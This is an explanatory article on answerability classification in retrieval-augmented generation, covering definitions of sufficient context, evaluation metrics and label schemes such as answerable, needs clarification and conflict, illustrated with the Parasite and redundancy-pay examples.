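# Answerability classification before generation in retrieval-augmented systems

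## How a system answers from retrieved documents, and where the check comes in

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents relevant to a question, and a language model writes an answer with those documents in its prompt, the text it receives as input. Without the documents, the model has only its parametric knowledge, meaning what it recalls from training. That knowledge stops at some date and doesn't include a company's internal files. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term for a system that joined a language model to a searchable copy of Wikipedia. RAG has since become the default way to adapt a model to knowledge outside its parameters, according to the review *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026).

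Answerability classification adds a check to this process before the model writes anything. A component reads the question and the retrieved documents and labels whether the documents contain enough information to answer the question. Depending on the label, the system can answer, ask the user for a missing detail, search again or decline.

### From question to answer

Before anyone asks a question, the operator splits the documents into chunks, typically of a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words), and runs each chunk through an encoder, a model that turns text into a vector (a long list of numbers). The encoder is trained to give texts of similar meaning vectors that are close together. The stored vectors form the index. Lewis and colleagues split all of Wikipedia, as of December 2018, into 21 million 100-word chunks.

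When a question comes in, an encoder also turns it into a vector, and the search returns the *k* chunks whose vectors are nearest to it. Farivar (2025), in *Semantic Search for Information Retrieval*, describes this method, semantic search, as ranking by closeness of contextual meaning. The system that Lewis and colleagues built measured nearness by inner product, which is found by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. It kept the chunks with the highest totals, and they trained it with *k* set to 5 or 10.

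The software then puts the retrieved chunks into the prompt with the question. Together, these chunks are called the context, and the model call that writes the answer the user sees is called the generator. Systems often add other steps, such as rewriting the question into a better search query or reordering the chunks before they go to the generator. In the "agentic" systems that Tang and colleagues review, the model decides what to search for and when to stop.

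The search always returns its top *k* passages, even if the answer is nowhere in the index, because some chunks are always nearest. An index of cookery books, given a question about inheritance tax, will return passages about cooking. *Semantics Delivery Network* (Hua and Xiao, 2026) contrasts this with an ordinary web cache, which looks up a page by its exact address and reports a miss when it does not hold that page. Semantic search has no such signal. An operator could demand a minimum similarity score, but the paper lists retrieval scores only as imperfect clues to a gap in the index. Gaps are harder to detect when the passages, unlike those in the cookery example, are on exactly the right topic.

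### One question, three passages

Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, give a small example. The question is "When was Parasite's director born?", and the index holds these passages:

- *Parasite* had Bong Joon-ho as its director.
- Bong Joon-ho's year of birth is 1969.
- *Parasite* won an award in 2019.

Suppose the search returns the director passage and the birth-year passage. A reader can identify the film's director from the first and find the director's birth year, 1969, in the second. Questions that require linking facts like this are called multi-hop questions.

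Now suppose it returns the director passage and the award passage instead. Both are plainly relevant. Both name the film, which the birth-year passage never does, so a ranking by topic or shared words could easily prefer them. But neither contains a birth year, and someone who had only these two passages could not answer the question. The context is relevant and still not sufficient, where sufficient context means context that contains enough information to answer the question, whichever model reads it. (The birth-year passage alone would fall short too. It contains the string "1969", but nothing in it connects Bong to *Parasite*.)

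The award passage can mislead the system because it contains a year, which a system that has learned to answer "when" questions with a date may return. For *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) had people write unanswerable questions about paragraphs that contained a plausible wrong answer of this sort. When systems wrongly answered these questions, about half of their answers exactly matched the plausible wrong one, and the same was true of human readers.

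Given the director and award passages, a generator might write "1969", which is correct but comes from parametric knowledge, since nothing in the context supports it. It might write "2019" or some other wrong year, which is a hallucination, a plausible but false statement. Or it might abstain, declining to answer because the evidence or the model's knowledge is not enough. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, grade responses along these lines, as correct, hallucinated or abstained. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention, uses the term more broadly to include refusals based on human values.

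Systems sometimes answer correctly without support from the retrieved documents. The 2020 system of Lewis and colleagues was right 11.8% of the time on one set of questions when no retrieved document contained the answer. Hallucination is a bigger concern. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, as an exam does when a blank scores nothing. Retrieved text can make the problem worse. Rashtchian and Juan (2025) report in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* that Google's Gemma model answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context.

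### Between the search and the writing

The answerability classifier runs after retrieval and before generation. Lajewska and Balog (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Factual Response Generation*, put it there in a conversational search system so that the system could tell the user it had found no answer instead of summarising only loosely related passages. The classifier takes the question and the retrieved passages as input, and does not need a draft answer or information about the generator.

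The system also needs a gate, a rule that turns the label into an action. With the director and birth-year passages, the label is "sufficient" and the gate lets the generator write. With the director and award passages, the label is "insufficient", and a sensible gate might trigger a second search for Bong Joon-ho's date of birth. If the index contains the missing passage, the system can then answer without the user noticing that the first search fell short.

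Checks at other points in the process serve different purposes. Before retrieval, a system can decide whether it needs to search at all, but it has no evidence to judge yet. It can base this decision on the model's uncertainty about the question, for example, as in the methods that *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025) compares. After generation, a system can test whether the context supports the answer. The method in *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) does this by splitting the answer into separate claims and comparing each with the context.

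The idea of a sufficiency check predates RAG and comes from reading comprehension, where a system gets a question and a paragraph. In 2018, Rajpurkar and colleagues released SQuAD 2.0, a test that mixed answerable questions with more than 50,000 unanswerable ones and gave credit for abstaining. Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, examined why questions in two existing datasets had no answer, and found that for some the answer was on the web but the search had failed to retrieve the right article. In 2024, Lajewska and Balog extended the problem to sets of retrieved passages, and later that year Joren and colleagues defined sufficient context for RAG and had a language model label it. Chen and colleagues have since tried to make the same judgement with much smaller models.

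### Scoring the classifier and the system

Researchers score a classifier by comparing its labels with gold labels, which count as correct and often come from human raters. In an invented example of 100 questions, each with its context, 60 have sufficient context according to the gold labels and 40 do not.

| | Gold label "sufficient" | Gold label "insufficient" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier returns "sufficient" | 54 | 16 | 70 |
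| Classifier returns "insufficient" | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all labels that are correct, here 54 + 24 = 78 out of 100. It doesn't show which kinds of error the classifier makes. Precision for a label is the share of its uses that are correct. The classifier returned "insufficient" 30 times and was right 24 times, so its precision for that label is 0.80. Recall is the share of a label's true cases that the classifier finds. It found 24 of the 40 insufficient contexts and missed 16, so its recall is 0.60.

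F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. A classifier with a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1 gets an F1 of 0.18, while a plain average would give it 0.55. For "insufficient", F1 is 0.69. For "sufficient", precision is 54/70 = 0.77, recall is 54/60 = 0.90 and F1 is 0.83. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over all labels, here 0.76.

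Averaging the F1 scores of the two classes keeps a classifier from scoring well by always giving the same answer. A classifier that always returned "sufficient" would be 60% accurate on these cases but would miss every insufficient one. Its F1 for "insufficient" would be zero, and its macro F1 would be only 0.38.

*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) shows that macro F1 still depends on the mix of cases. Suppose the same classifier, with the same recall on each label, is run on 90 sufficient contexts and 10 insufficient ones. It labels 15 contexts "insufficient", 6 of them correctly, so precision for that label halves to 0.40. Macro F1 drops to 0.70, while accuracy rises to 87%. Scores from test sets with different mixes are therefore hard to compare.

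Some researchers also use the name macro F1 for a different formula, which first averages precision and recall over the labels and then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. In the example this formula gives 0.77, a harmless difference, but Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that the two scores can differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank classifiers differently.

All of these numbers describe the classifier, but users care about the answers, which two further measures describe. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. Suppose the generator answers all 100 questions and is right on 55 of the 60 with sufficient context and 14 of the 40 without it. (That second rate, 35%, is at the bottom of the 35–62% range that Joren and colleagues found for leading models.) Coverage is then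 100% and selective accuracy is 69%.

With a gate added, the generator writes only when the classifier returns "sufficient", which happens 70 times, so coverage falls to 70%. If the generator gets 50 of the 54 truly sufficient cases right, plus 6 of the 16 insufficient ones that the classifier let through, selective accuracy rises to 56/70, or 80%. Wrong answers fall from 31 to 14, but the system also loses 13 correct answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Joren and colleagues suggest strict settings for medicine and lenient ones for creative work.

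Many systems produce a score instead of a yes or no, and the operator picks the threshold above which the system answers. A higher threshold usually raises accuracy on the questions the system answers (selective accuracy) but lowers the share of questions it answers (coverage). For example, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) reports that when the system attempted 70% of questions, more than 80% of its answers were plausible and supported by the quoted source.

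A better confidence score can raise both coverage and selective accuracy. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a trained selector answered about 31 of every 100 trivia questions, compared with about 20 for an earlier filter, and selective accuracy rose from 77.0% to 85.5%. Most of the extra coverage came at the stricter of two confidence thresholds, where the earlier filter had returned only two answers, both correct.

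## What makes retrieved context sufficient

Scores like these depend on the gold labels, which depend on what the raters take "sufficient" to mean. Joren and colleagues define sufficient context formally in the final version of their paper, from 2025. They treat the context C as a set of facts. For a question Q, the pair (Q, C) has sufficient context if and only if there is an answer A′ such that "A′ is a plausible answer to the question Q given ...".

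A′ is "plausible" if it could be an answer to the question, whether or not it is factually correct. If the question is about someone's birthplace, A′ has to be a place. The definition requires only that some such answer exists, so a rater can apply it without knowing the correct answer or seeing what any model wrote.

A deployed system searches when it does not have the answer, so a check that compares the context with a known correct answer works only on test questions. The definition of sufficient context does not require a known answer. An operator can therefore score a classifier on test questions and then use it on live ones without changing what its labels mean.

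### Plausible answers and definitive ones

The same paper also describes sufficient context more loosely, as context that contains all the information needed for "a definitive answer". By this description, context can be insufficient because it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory, or because it lacks specialised knowledge that the question requires. Rashtchian and Juan give only the looser definition, as do Joren and colleagues in their conference slides.

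The two versions differ on conflicting evidence. If one retrieved page gives Bong Joon-ho's year of birth as 1969 and another gives 1959, either year is a plausible answer given the context. The formal definition, read literally, therefore makes the context sufficient, while the looser wording makes it insufficient because the pages contradict each other. The two versions also differ on vague evidence. If the only clue is that Bong was "about fifty" when *Parasite* won an award in 2019, then 1969 is plausible but not definitive, so the context is sufficient under the formal definition but not under the looser wording.

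In the formal definition, the phrase "given the information in C" has to mean that the context supports the answer, not just that the answer is compatible with it. Otherwise the definition would exclude very little, since 1969 is a plausible birth year for many film directors. Joren and colleagues add three remarks on hard cases, which bring the formal definition closer to the looser wording.

### The hard cases

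Joren and colleagues first published the following examples in November 2024. In one, the question is where Bob was born, and the context gives only his mother's birthplace, New York. This context is insufficient because a rater should not assume a connection that it doesn't contain. It becomes sufficient if it also includes the facts that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York, because a reader can then infer that Bob was born there.

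The paper's definition of sufficient context allows chains of up to four reasoning steps, or hops, which matches the longest questions in MuSiQue, one of the datasets it analyses. A context that requires six steps would therefore be insufficient, even if a patient reader could work out the answer from it. One of the paper's examples asks how many cyclists have won all three women's Grand Tour equivalents in the same year. Answering it means checking lists of events against lists of winners, year by year. The autorater, a language model that labels contexts in place of a human, marked the context insufficient, and the paper classifies the case as "too many hops".

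The context "Bob lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question "What country does Bob live in?", because Paris could be in France or Texas. It becomes sufficient if it also includes the fact that Bob took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, because nobody can take a train from Texas to France. Joren and colleagues call this conclusion "almost certain", so a definitive answer does not have to be logically proven.

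In the last case the question is "What sport does Bob play?", and the context describes a Bob from New York who plays basketball and a Bob from California who plays volleyball. Joren and colleagues count this as sufficient, because the context has an answer whichever Bob the user means. It would be insufficient if the context didn't distinguish the two men.

Two possible countries make a context insufficient while two possible sports don't, because of what the user can be expected to know. Someone asking about Bob's sport presumably knows which Bob they mean, and can pick out the right sport from an answer that covers both. Someone asking which country Bob lives in can't be expected to know which Paris it is. A generator that answers only "basketball" may still be wrong about the Bob in question, even though its context is sufficient.

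The original version treated Paris as an ambiguous question and the two sports as an ambiguous context. The final version swaps these labels but keeps both verdicts, which suggests that the categories are less certain than the verdicts. When a question is ambiguous, the context must both resolve the ambiguity and answer the resolved question. When the context is ambiguous, it must contain enough to distinguish the questions that would lead to each answer. By the second rule, the two birth years for Bong would be insufficient, since both answer the same question about the same man. The remarks therefore resolve the conflict in favour of the looser wording, and a rater should use them together with the definition.

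Context that covers only part of a question is insufficient. The paper gives the example of a question about which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The context lists actresses but not their roles in the series. Chen and colleagues explicitly require the passages to support a complete answer, including any intermediate facts.

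### Relevance, entailment, truth and correct answers

Relevance is one of several properties that are easily confused with sufficiency. The award passage about *Parasite* was relevant but didn't help answer the question. Rashtchian and Juan give another example, a question asking which famous laboratory had the room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error code its name. A passage explaining what a 404 error means is highly relevant but insufficient, because it doesn't mention a laboratory. A passage that traces the code to Room 404 at CERN, the European physics laboratory, is sufficient.

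Entailment is closer to sufficiency, but it concerns a particular answer. Joren and colleagues build on a test that Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) set out in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A statement is attributable to a source if a "generic hearer" would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that it is true "according to" that source. For instance, if a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album, a hearer can agree that he was 25 when the album came out.

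The entailment check requires a rater to have an answer to compare with the context. Context that entails this answer is sufficient, but context can also be sufficient without entailing it. For example, the number of major food allergens that US labels must list rose from eight to nine when sesame was added in 2023. If a test set still gives eight as the answer, an up-to-date page will fail the check even though it answers the question. The same problem arises when the stored answer and the context are about different people with the same name.

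Joren and colleagues measured the gap between entailment and sufficiency on 115 questions and contexts that people had labelled. An entailment model that was given the correct answer was right for 94% of the contexts it called sufficient, but it found only 73% of the contexts that people had labelled sufficient. This pattern is expected if entailment is narrower than sufficiency, although the model's mistakes will also have lowered the second figure.

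Context can be sufficient even when its sources are wrong. If the birth-year passage in the *Parasite* example mistakenly gave 1959, the context would still be sufficient, and a generator that followed it would give the wrong year. The CERN passage is also sufficient, although its story about Room 404 is a web legend. Rashkin and colleagues likewise treat the quality of a source as separate from whether a statement is attributable to it.

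A sufficiency check therefore offers little protection against false documents, and a fabricated page that answers the question directly will pass more easily than an accurate page that answers half of it. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a study of tampering with retrieved passages, points out that when an operator tells a model to answer only from the context, a corrupted context becomes the only information the model may use. The looser wording helps somewhat if the search also returns an accurate page, because the added contradiction turns a sufficient context into an insufficient one.

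Finally, sufficient context does not guarantee a correct answer. A passage with the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films (178, 179 and 201 minutes) is enough to work out the length of the trilogy, but a model can still add the numbers incorrectly. Joren and colleagues tested models on difficult questions whose contexts human raters marked sufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a leading model in 2024, answered 84% correctly and hallucinated on 14%, while the smaller Gemma 27B answered 71% correctly and hallucinated on 25%.

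*Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) found a similar pattern with a cruder test, whether the correct answer appeared anywhere in the context. The average F1, which here measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, was 0.596 when the context contained the correct answer and 0.123 when it didn't. The study also found that cutting passages to fit a length limit removed the answer for 27% of the questions in HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions about Wikipedia, for which the search had found every necessary paragraph. A classifier should therefore judge the trimmed text that the generator will receive, not the full search results.

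### Whose knowledge counts

Chen and colleagues argue that whether passages answer a question depends on the question and the passages, not on the model that reads them. If so, the same answerability label applies whichever model generates the answer.

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, start from the opposite end. They measure how useful a passage *d* is to a model L on a question *q*:

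u(d; L, q) = Acc(L(q, d)) − Acc(L(q, ∅))

A passage is useful to a model if the model's answer is more accurate with the passage than without any passage. This requires the passage to contain relevant information that the model lacks and can use.

On two sets of questions drawn from real web searches, only about half of the passages that people had marked as evidence were useful to a given model. The models tested were Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen3. Models did best with passages selected for them. Qwen3-32B, for example, answered 82% of one set correctly with the passages useful to it, compared with 74% with the human-marked ones. Passages selected for a different model generally worked worse than the human-marked ones.

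Models do well with passages selected this way partly because a passage counts as useful only if it leads the model to a correct answer. If a model can already answer a question, no passage counts as useful for it, however clear the evidence. The measure also evaluates passages one at a time, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. In the *Parasite* example, a model that knew neither fact might not benefit from either passage alone, although the two together are sufficient.

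But the results also show a real difference between what suits people and what suits models. The human-marked passages that didn't help a model tended to have higher perplexity for it, meaning the text was harder for the model to predict. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that some passages are easy for people to follow but hard for a particular model. This is useful when choosing passages for one generator, but it doesn't make the passages less sufficient as evidence.

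The two notions of sufficiency lead to different decisions when the model already knows the answer. In one example from *In RAG We Trust?*, the model was asked which team Kaepernick played for. It answered "San Francisco 49ers" without any context, but replied "Not enough information" when given retrieved passages that lacked the answer and told to use only the context. Given three true but off-topic passages, it abstained in all 147 runs. Overall accuracy was about six points higher with no context than with the untampered search results, though the instructions for the two conditions necessarily differed. An operator who wants as many correct answers as possible would count the abstentions as failures, but one who needs a document to support every answer would count them as correct, and needs a definition of sufficiency that ignores what the model knows.

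Joren and colleagues are not entirely consistent about whether sufficiency depends on the model's parametric knowledge. They define sufficiency only by the information in the context, but in their introduction they describe the ideal system as one that answers when the context and the model's parametric knowledge are together enough.

Chen and colleagues' argument is better when the check has to work with any generator, but it needs a qualification, because no passage is sufficient for a reader who knows nothing. The example of Bob's train depends on knowing that there is no railway from Texas to France, and adding up the *Lord of the Rings* running times requires knowing that these three films make up the trilogy. *A Framework for Evaluation of Machine Reading Comprehension Gold Standards* (2020) catalogues test questions whose passages leave out knowledge the reader needs. One question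 asks which position scored the shortest touchdown in an American football game, and the passage refers to a player as "RB Cecil Sapp", so the reader has to know that RB stands for running back.

A common solution is to assume a standard reader. The instructions to question writers in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (2022) allow general background knowledge and reasonable inference, but not specialised knowledge. The instructions give the example of a sentence about Marilyn Monroe straightening her curly hair and dyeing it blonde to get more modelling work. A reader can infer that she was probably born with curly hair, but the writers may not ask about her trademark red lipstick, because the sentence doesn't mention it. Rashkin and colleagues similarly assume a "generic hearer", and Joren and colleagues, in looser wording, also exclude specialised knowledge.

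If sufficiency is judged for a standard reader, it depends on some background knowledge but not on which model writes the answer. Raters can still disagree about what that reader knows. Joren and colleagues give a borderline case in which the question asks who first voiced the character whose series includes the video game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The context describes the game and names Walt Disney as the voice of Mickey Mouse in cartoons, but it doesn't say the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series. The autorater labelled the context insufficient, though many people would have made the connection from the title without noticing.

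### Three ways evidence falls short

Chen and colleagues distinguish three problems with retrieved evidence, and these can overlap. In the first, the passages don't cover part of the question, as in the case of the actress and her television role. *SURE-RAG* (2026), which tests methods for checking evidence, creates such examples from HotpotQA questions by removing at least one fact needed for the answer.

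Passages can also be on topic without containing the answer. Suppose the system has the passages about *Parasite*'s director and his year of birth, but the question is now where he was born. Both passages are about the right man, but neither gives his birthplace. The same context was sufficient for the question of when he was born.

Shared vocabulary is a poor guide to whether a passage answers a question written about it. On SQuAD 2.0, Chen and colleagues scored questions by how many of their words appeared in the passage. This score ranked an answerable question above an unrelated one 99.3% of the time, but only 57.3% of the time when people had written the unanswerable question about the same passage, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. *SURE-RAG* includes harder cases, in which passages share many words with the question but lack the relationship it depends on. A passage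 might name both Bong and a city without saying whether he was born there.

The remaining problem is support spread across several passages. This evidence is insufficient only if one of the pieces is missing. Chen and colleagues list it as a type of insufficient evidence, but they describe passages that are insufficient individually and sufficient together. Even when all the pieces are present, a classifier that grades each passage separately will reject all of them.

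Context can be sufficient even when the facts needed for an answer are far apart. In their slides, Joren and colleagues use the question of how many Nobel Peace Prize winners have been assassinated, with a context of about 500,000 characters that lists the winners and describes what happened to them. The context is sufficient because a reader can find Martin Luther King Jr., Anwar El-Sadat and Yitzhak Rabin in it and count them, even if it never states the total.

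## Labels for the verdict: answerable, needs clarification, not answerable and others

A system that finds its context insufficient can search again, ask the user a question or decline to answer. The label "insufficient" doesn't indicate which of these would help, so researchers have proposed schemes with more labels. An extra label creates more chances for the classifier to make mistakes, so it is worth having only if the system does something different because of it.

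*PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026) describes a legal assistant that is asked, "Am I entitled to redundancy pay?", the money an employer owes to staff whose jobs it cuts. The search finds the right rule, under which employees qualify after two years of continuous service, and the generator answers yes based on that rule. The answer is wrong because the user has worked there for only fourteen months, which the system never established.

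Three versions of this case bring out the differences between the schemes:

- The length of service is unknown. The search returns the two-year rule, but the user hasn't mentioned how long they have worked there.
- The rule is missing. The user mentions fourteen months of service, but the passages only explain how employers choose which jobs to cut.
- The documents disagree. The user mentions fourteen months of service, and one page gives the requirement as two years while another gives it as one.

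Joren and colleagues use the simplest scheme, which labels context as either sufficient or insufficient. The context is clearly insufficient when the rule is missing, and also when the documents disagree, at least if the answer has to be definitive.

The case with the unknown length of service is harder, and two careful raters could disagree about it. If the user needs a yes or a no, the context is insufficient, because it lacks a fact the answer depends on. But the user presumably knows when they started the job, just as someone asking which sport Bob plays presumably knows which Bob they mean. The answer "yes, if you have worked there for at least two years" covers both possibilities, and the user can pick the one that applies. By that reasoning, the context is sufficient and the system doesn't need to ask for clarification.

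A gate with only two labels can still do more than answer or decline. Rashtchian and Juan suggest, for example, retrieving more context or reordering the passages. But the gate has to treat all insufficient contexts alike, even when more retrieval can't supply the missing fact, such as when a legal question depends on how long someone has been in their job.

### Known and missing variables

Baidya adds a label for questions that the user could help to answer. The classifier returns "answerable", "needs clarification" or "not answerable", and the corresponding actions are to answer, ask or abstain. The reasoning starts from what Baidya calls the information state of a question *q*:

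S(q) = (V_known, V_missing, C)

V_known is the set of entities and attributes that appear in the question or the retrieved context. V_missing is the set of things that the answer requires but that appear in neither. C holds any constraints and the earlier conversation. The incompleteness ratio is the missing share of the total:

I(q) = |V_missing| / (|V_known| + |V_missing|)

The vertical bars stand for the number of items in a set. The system should answer when the ratio is close to 0. It should ask the user when the ratio is between 0 and 1 and the missing information is recoverable, meaning that the user could plausibly supply it. It should abstain when the ratio is close to 1 or the missing information is irrecoverable.

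Suppose the length of service is unknown. The known items might be the type of payment and the two-year requirement, so one item of three is missing and the ratio is 1/3. The user can probably supply the missing fact, so the label is "needs clarification". If the rule is missing instead, the known items are the type of payment and the fourteen months of service, and the ratio is again 1/3. But the user can't be expected to know the rule, since that is what they came to find out, so the label is "not answerable". Because the ratio is the same in both cases, the choice between asking and declining in this example depends only on recoverability.

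The ratio also gives every item the same weight. If the passages named seventeen other entities, such as government departments and court cases, the ratio would fall from 1/3 to 1/20, which is close to 0, although the question would be no easier to answer. Baidya also states a stricter version of the rule for answering, which avoids this problem by requiring that nothing is missing and that the evidence provides a complete line of reasoning. Baidya proposes that the risk of hallucination rises with the ratio, but offers no statistical test of this.

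### What the user can be expected to know

Distinguishing between asking for clarification and declining to answer is useful because, as Baidya points out, a single confidence score merges two situations that call for different responses. Refusing a user who left out one fact denies them an answer they could easily have had, while a clarifying question doesn't help a user whose topic the documents don't cover.

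Recoverability depends on what the user knows, but the classifier sees only the question and the context. Most people can say when they started a job. Someone who works through an agency may not know whether the law counts them as an employee, and the two-year rule applies only to employees. Both are missing facts about the user, but the user can easily supply only the first. The system has to decide whether to ask before it can tell whether the user knows the answer.

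Baidya recognises part of this problem and says the ideal clarifying question asks for a necessary fact that the user is likely to know. In practice, the software chooses the missing item whose wording is most similar to the known items, and Baidya did not test how well this works. Similar wording is weak evidence of what someone knows. For example, "employment status" and "length of service" are about equally close in meaning to "redundancy pay", so similarity does not indicate which one the user is more likely to know.

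A later version of the system judges recoverability with a knowledge graph, a network of entities and relations that software extracts from the documents. A missing item counts as recoverable if the software can attach a placeholder for it to something already in the graph. For the question "What do we know about Cove Reber?", one of the paper's examples, the software attached a placeholder to the node for the United States. A clarifying question might establish which Reber the user means, but it won't produce the facts that the documents lack, because those are what the user is asking for. The graph shows how close a question is to the topics in the documents, not whether the user could supply the missing information.

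A cruder rule would avoid some of this guesswork by treating facts about the user's own circumstances as recoverable, and facts about the law or the wider world as not. It would still misclassify the agency worker case, but a classifier could apply it from the question and context alone, and human raters could use it when they write the gold labels.

### When documents disagree

Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, predict one of three labels from a language model's internal signals. The label is "answer" if the retrieved documents support exactly one answer, "conflict" if they support more than one, and "refuse" if they don't contain enough information to answer.

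One argument for labeling conflicting evidence separately from missing evidence is that a model that answers confidently from contradictory documents fails differently from one that answers with no evidence. The best response also differs, because a system that detects a conflict can show the user both answers and their sources, which a system without evidence can't do.

For a user with fourteen months of service, the page that requires two years supports "no" and the page that requires one year supports "yes". There are two grounded answers, so the label is "conflict". If the user had worked there for three years, both pages would support "yes". The pages would still contradict each other, but the system could give the one grounded answer. A component that only looked for contradictions between passages would withhold that answer.

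The rule can also fail in the other direction. In the example of the two Bobs, "basketball" and "volleyball" are both grounded, and each is true of one Bob. The documents don't contradict each other, and the user needs to be told that there are two Bobs. Huq and colleagues avoid such cases in their dataset by building each conflict from two versions of the same document with different answers. Real search results are likely to contain both genuine conflicts and cases like the two Bobs.

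Baidya's system checks separately for conflicting passages and, if it finds any, asks the user a clarifying question. This makes sense if the passages apply to different countries, because the user can say where they work. If one passage is out of date, a clarifying question doesn't help, because the user has no way of knowing which one it is.

*SURE-RAG* also has a label for evidence that contradicts an answer, "refuted", alongside "supported" and "insufficient". These labels are much like those of FEVER, a dataset for checking claims against Wikipedia. A system can use "refuted" only once it has a candidate answer. For example, if the user has worked for fourteen months and the draft answer is "yes", the two-year rule refutes it. Before the system drafts an answer, the same evidence makes the question answerable, and the answer is "no".

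### When the context covers part of the question

Users often ask for several things at once. In *Assessing the Answerability of Queries in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) study assistants that write code from a software library's documentation. They call a query answerable if the retrieved function descriptions are enough to resolve every request in it, partially answerable if they resolve only some, and unanswerable if they resolve none. Of the 1,016 queries in their benchmark, 241 are partially answerable.

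In their experiments, however, only answerable queries go to the code generator, so users get the same result whether a query is labeled partially answerable or unanswerable. The partially answerable label could be useful if the assistant wrote the code it had documentation for and pointed out what was missing.

Whether that would help depends on how the query is incomplete. Kim and colleagues created some of their partial cases by joining two related queries, only one of which the documentation could resolve. A developer would probably be glad to have one of the two answers. They created other cases by removing some of the function descriptions that a query needed. If all the functions in the query had to work together, half of the code might be useless.

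*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) avoids a label for partial coverage by judging each part of a question separately. In one example, an applicant asks an admissions assistant whether a degree from abroad will be accepted, what English test score they need and whether their grades are good enough. The reference material covers only the first two points. A single verdict for the whole question would class the context as insufficient, and a strict gate would then withhold two good answers because the third point isn't covered.

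Mohammadi's verdicts grade finished responses, but they depend on labelling each part as covered or not covered, which a classifier could do before generation. The pilot has 30 cases with 50 covered and 40 uncovered parts. The partial contexts contain traps that would make this labelling difficult. For instance, one includes the facts that visa applicants pay a health surcharge and that their dependants have the same entitlement to healthcare as they do, but not what the surcharge buys. The context therefore doesn't establish that healthcare is free for the whole family, though a reader could easily infer it.

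A generator may not need these labels if it has clear instructions. When Mohammadi gave models the material without telling them how to use it, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the parts of a question that the material didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. Adding one sentence that told them to answer only from the material, and to say when it didn't cover a part, reduced these rates to 0% and 6%, although Llama also began to withhold answers to 7% of the covered parts. One person wrote all 30 cases, so the figures are only indicative. Labels for each part would still be useful alongside this instruction because a system could run a second search for just the uncovered parts.

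The parts of a question can also depend on each other. Mohammadi chose parts that rest on different knowledge, but a user might ask whether they are entitled to redundancy pay and how much they will get. If the context doesn't show whether they are entitled, a formula for the amount is of limited use.

### Graded evidence

The Evidence Sufficiency Benchmark, which Hantian Zhang and Wentai Wu published in 2026, has a finer scale for grading evidence, with five levels. Mohammadi reports that one level is partial support from which a reader can still infer an answer. A news story might fit this level if it reports that a tribunal rejected a redundancy claim because fourteen months of service was too short. The story doesn't give the rule, but a user with fourteen months of service can infer that they probably don't qualify.

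A system could respond to this level with a hedged answer. But if it can only answer, ask for clarification or abstain, the operator has to assign each level to one of these actions, which reduces the five labels to at most three. The finer levels then work like a numerical score with an adjustable threshold.

*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) measures sufficiency by how often a particular model answers correctly from a given state of the evidence. This is a natural way to estimate whether that model will succeed, but a success rate of 40% doesn't show whether the system lacks a rule or a fact about the user.

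### One question under five schemes

The table applies the schemes with clear decision rules to the three versions of the redundancy question.

| Scheme | Length of service unknown | Rule missing | Documents disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient / insufficient | Insufficient, unless a conditional answer counts | Insufficient | Insufficient |
| Answerable / needs clarification / not answerable | Needs clarification | Not answerable | Needs clarification, through a separate conflict check |
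| Answer / refuse / conflict | Refuse | Refuse | Conflict |
| Answerable / partially answerable / unanswerable | Unanswerable | Unanswerable | No rule for conflict |
| A verdict for each part | Not covered | Not covered | No rule for conflict |

The schemes for partial coverage don't help here because the question contains a single request. Only Baidya's labels separate an unknown length of service from a missing rule, and only the labels of Huq and colleagues identify a disagreement between sources. An operator would have to combine the two schemes into four labels for the system to ask when the length of service is unknown, decline when the rule is missing and show both sources when they disagree.

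Even a four-label scheme would have no label for searching again. When the rule is missing, a system using Baidya's scheme abstains because the user can't supply it. But the rule may be in the index, on a page that the search failed to return.

### Three gaps behind "needs clarification"

In everyday use, "this question needs clarification" can mean that the question is ambiguous, that a fact about the user is missing, or that a document is missing. All three problems can arise with the redundancy question, and each has a different remedy.

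The question is ambiguous because "redundancy pay" can mean the legal minimum or a larger sum promised in an employment contract. The system can ask which the user means or answer for both. If a fact about the user is missing, such as their length of service, the question is clear but the answer depends on that fact. The system can ask for it, give a conditional answer or, in a company's internal assistant, look it up in the staff records. If the page with the two-year rule is missing, the system should search again, because asking the user would waste their time and might suggest that they had phrased the question badly.

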